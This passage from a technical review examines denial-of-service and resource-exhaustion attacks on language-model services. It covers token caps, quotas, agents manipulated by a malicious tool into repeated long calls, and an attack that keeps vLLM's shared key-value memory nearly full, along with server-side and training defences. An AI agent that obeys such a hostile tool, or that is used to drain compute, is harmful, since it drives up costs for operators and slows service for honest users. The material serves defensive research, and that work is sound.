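A token cap cuts off long answers to ordinary and hostile prompts alike. A cap of 12,000 tokens, about the average length of a reply to a contest mathematics problem in the ReasoningBomb experiments, would cut off many of those replies and still leave the attacker with nearly two-thirds of the original effect. Caps are a particular problem for reasoning models, because the cap may stop the model before it has written any answer, and the operator must still pay for the 12,000 tokens.

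Quotas and admission control can refuse honest users. Gu and colleagues tested these defenses on the two-part image classifier from *GateDrain*, in which a small device sends difficult images to a larger model in the cloud. Quotas for each sender and priority for logged-in senders protected logged-in users, but didn't limit the total load from an attacker with many identities. Adding a combined limit on all anonymous senders cut the 99th-percentile waiting time for normal requests from about 1.7 seconds to about 85 milliseconds. But it also raised the share of honest anonymous requests that the cloud refused from 2.8% to 52.1%. Modelled accuracy across all honest requests fell from 89.7% to 85.5%, because the small device had to classify the refused images itself.

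An attacker can also stay within every limit. *ThinkTrap* (2025) describes a slow denial-of-service attack in which the attacker sends prompts no faster than the service allows and relies on each one producing a long reply. The tests capped replies at 4,096 tokens. At one request every ten seconds, replies of that length would total about 35 million tokens a day from a single account. A token quota would catch this sooner than a request quota, but the attacker could still divide the traffic among accounts.

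AI agents weaken a cap on single replies even more, because they write many replies to complete one task. If the cap is *M* tokens and the task takes *n* replies, the agent can write up to *nM* tokens. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a malicious outside tool that got them to call it repeatedly and write long requests. Each reply was capped at 16,384 tokens. On one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B wrote an average of 81,830 tokens per task, about five times the cap, compared with 260 when the tool was normal. In 96.2% of cases, the attack lengthened the work and the agent still completed the task, close to its normal success rate of 98.1%. The largest increase was 658-fold, for Mistral Large, from 87 tokens to 57,255.

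A budget for the whole task would stop this, provided the software counts every reply and tool call towards it. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that in a system with several stages, an attacker can stay within each stage's limit and still overload the whole system unless something tracks the total.

### A costly request and an unavailable service

Most of the experiments on text generators measured how much computation the attacker's own request used. An operator who pays for that computation loses money, but whether other customers notice depends on the rest of the system.

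Suppose an attack slows one stage of a pipeline by a factor *A*, and that stage normally takes a share *f* of the total time. If the stages run one after another, the whole pipeline slows by

$$1 + f\,(A - 1)$$

Gu and colleagues apply this to SlowTrack, an attack on vehicles' object-tracking systems. The attack slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the pipeline's running time.

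Sharing can have the opposite effect. In the simplest textbook queue, the average time a request spends waiting and running is

$$\frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

where *s* is the time it takes to process and ρ is the share of the server's capacity in use. If an attack doubles the load from 20% to 40%, this time rises by a third. If it doubles the load from 45% to 90%, the time rises more than fivefold. In the *GateDrain* experiments, the attack only slightly more than doubled demand on the cloud, but near full capacity it multiplied the slowest normal waiting times by 2.3 to 12.8, depending on how unevenly requests arrived.

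### An attack on the server's shared memory

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, the scheduler study by Wang, Fan and colleagues, measured this effect on other users directly. They ran their main tests on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. It uses continuous batching, writing one token for each running request in turn and starting the next request when a reply ends. A very long reply therefore occupies one place in the batch, but the others keep opening up for new users.

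Wang, Fan and colleagues show that, while memory is plentiful and the server isn't close to full, one hostile request adds at most

$$\frac{T_{\text{read}}}{B}$$

to another user's average wait for a first token. Here $T_{\text{read}}$ is the time the server takes to read the hostile prompt and *B* is the number of places in the batch. With 16 places and a reading time of 100 milliseconds, this is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile reply doesn't appear in the expression. In a test with 16 places, 50% to 75% of requests came from LoopLLM, the attack that traps a model in repetition, and other users' wait rose by only 3% to 5.7%.

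The requests do share memory. For each running request, the server stores data about all the text so far in the key-value cache, which grows with every token. When the memory is full, vLLM by default holds the next request in the queue until there is room, even if a smaller request behind it would fit. If the running requests need still more room, vLLM removes the newest one and later has to redo its work. Wang, Fan and colleagues designed an attack that fills this memory with long replies and then keeps it almost full, so that the server keeps removing and redoing requests.

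The table shows other users' average wait for a first token, in seconds. The last two rows show the attack on shared memory, first with ordinary prompts and then with ExtendAttack prompts, which make a model spend tokens decoding disguised text.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
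| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Shared memory, ordinary prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Shared memory, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

Engorgio, which delays the end-of-sequence token, left the wait for the first token almost unchanged, though it made each later token about 38% slower on Qwen3-8B. The attack with ordinary prompts raised the average wait on that model from 0.15 seconds to 11.05. The delay was very uneven, and the slowest 1% of requests, which waited about 400 seconds or more, account for at least 4 seconds of that average.

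Wang, Fan and colleagues conclude that attacks on the model are largely ineffective against modern servers, but their own results are more mixed. LoopLLM made users of Qwen3-8B wait 12 times as long as normal, and on the DeepSeek model ExtendAttack alone had a larger effect than the memory attack with ordinary prompts. Attacks on the model and attacks on memory also overlap, because enough long replies fill the memory even if the attacker isn't trying to.

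The result also depends on the software. On SGLang, another serving program, Engorgio raised the average wait for Gemma3-12B to 201 seconds and LoopLLM raised it to 267, compared with 212 for the memory attack. SGLang reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens per request, so requests that might produce long replies reserve all the available memory before filling it. But Engorgio again had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B.

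### Server settings that weaken the attack

The main tests used vLLM's default settings on one machine, with models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. All users shared one pool of memory, with no quota on how much of it each could hold, and the server didn't filter prompts. The attacker could see when each token arrived, which gives a good indication of how full the memory is. Wang, Fan and colleagues attacked no public service, and they list several changes that would weaken the attack:

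- A hard cap on output length removes the long replies that fill the memory. The Llama model that resisted the attack ran with a strict length limit.
- A memory quota for each customer keeps any one of them from filling the pool. It has to apply to the person or company behind the accounts, because an attacker can open several.
- Letting small requests skip ahead, or giving each user a fair turn, removes most of the wait for a first token. Replies still arrive slowly, and strict fairness can starve honest users with long documents.
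- Sending text in larger chunks hides the timing of single tokens. The attacker then has to guess how full the memory is. In a separate test, an attack that sent long requests without this feedback raised the average wait to 3.6 seconds, compared with 12.1 for the full attack.
- More hardware raises the amount of memory the attacker has to fill. Spreading the model over eight graphics processors neutralised an attack of fixed strength, though a richer attacker could send more.

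Only the extra hardware was tested directly as a defence. The case for the other changes rests mostly on how the attack works, and Wang, Fan and colleagues leave a full evaluation to future work. They also argue that hard length caps can't last, because customers increasingly want models that handle very long texts.

### What remains for training to do

This attack uses ordinary prompts that request long outputs, which the model produces. Adversarial training corrects a model's output on hostile inputs, but an honest customer would want this output, so there is no error to correct. Whether the request is harmful depends on how full the server's memory is and how many similar requests the same customer has sent. This information is available to the serving software but not to the model.

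Training could still help against the stronger version of the attack. On Qwen3-8B, ExtendAttack's prompts more than tripled the wait compared with ordinary prompts. Training a model to deal briefly with disguised text might remove that extra delay, but an attacker could still cause the 11-second wait with ordinary prompts.

A better argument for training is that it could allow tighter caps on reply length. Suppose an operator is willing to cut off 1% of replies to honest users, and the longest 1% currently exceed 8,000 tokens, so the cap has to be 8,000. If training for brevity lowers that figure to 3,000 without making the answers worse, the operator can lower the cap to match, and the most an attacker can draw from one request falls by more than 60%. Filling a server with room for 200,000 tokens of replies would then take 67 simultaneous replies of maximum length instead of 25, which makes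 the attack easier to catch with a quota.

With a cap in place, training only has to shorten replies to legitimate requests, because the cap limits the length of replies to hostile ones. Ordinary training for brevity, such as NVIDIA's, may therefore be enough, and it is much better tested than adversarial training against resource exhaustion. Adversarial training would help further only if it made replies to hostile requests much shorter than the cap allows.

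No published study appears to have tested a trained model together with enforced limits, and Gu and colleagues found no defence of any kind that researchers had tested across a whole system under attack. *PD3F* comes closest because it combines scheduling with shorter replies, but it shortens them by adjusting the model's output during generation rather than by training the model. For Llama 70B under AutoDoS, replacing its reputation-based scheduling with simple turn-taking cut the rate of completed honest requests by about two-thirds. Without the early stopping that shortens replies, the server took 3.6 times as long to process all requests. To test training directly, researchers would need to lower the cap on reply length as far as the trained model allows without truncating a larger share of honest replies, then measure how long other users wait during a new attack.
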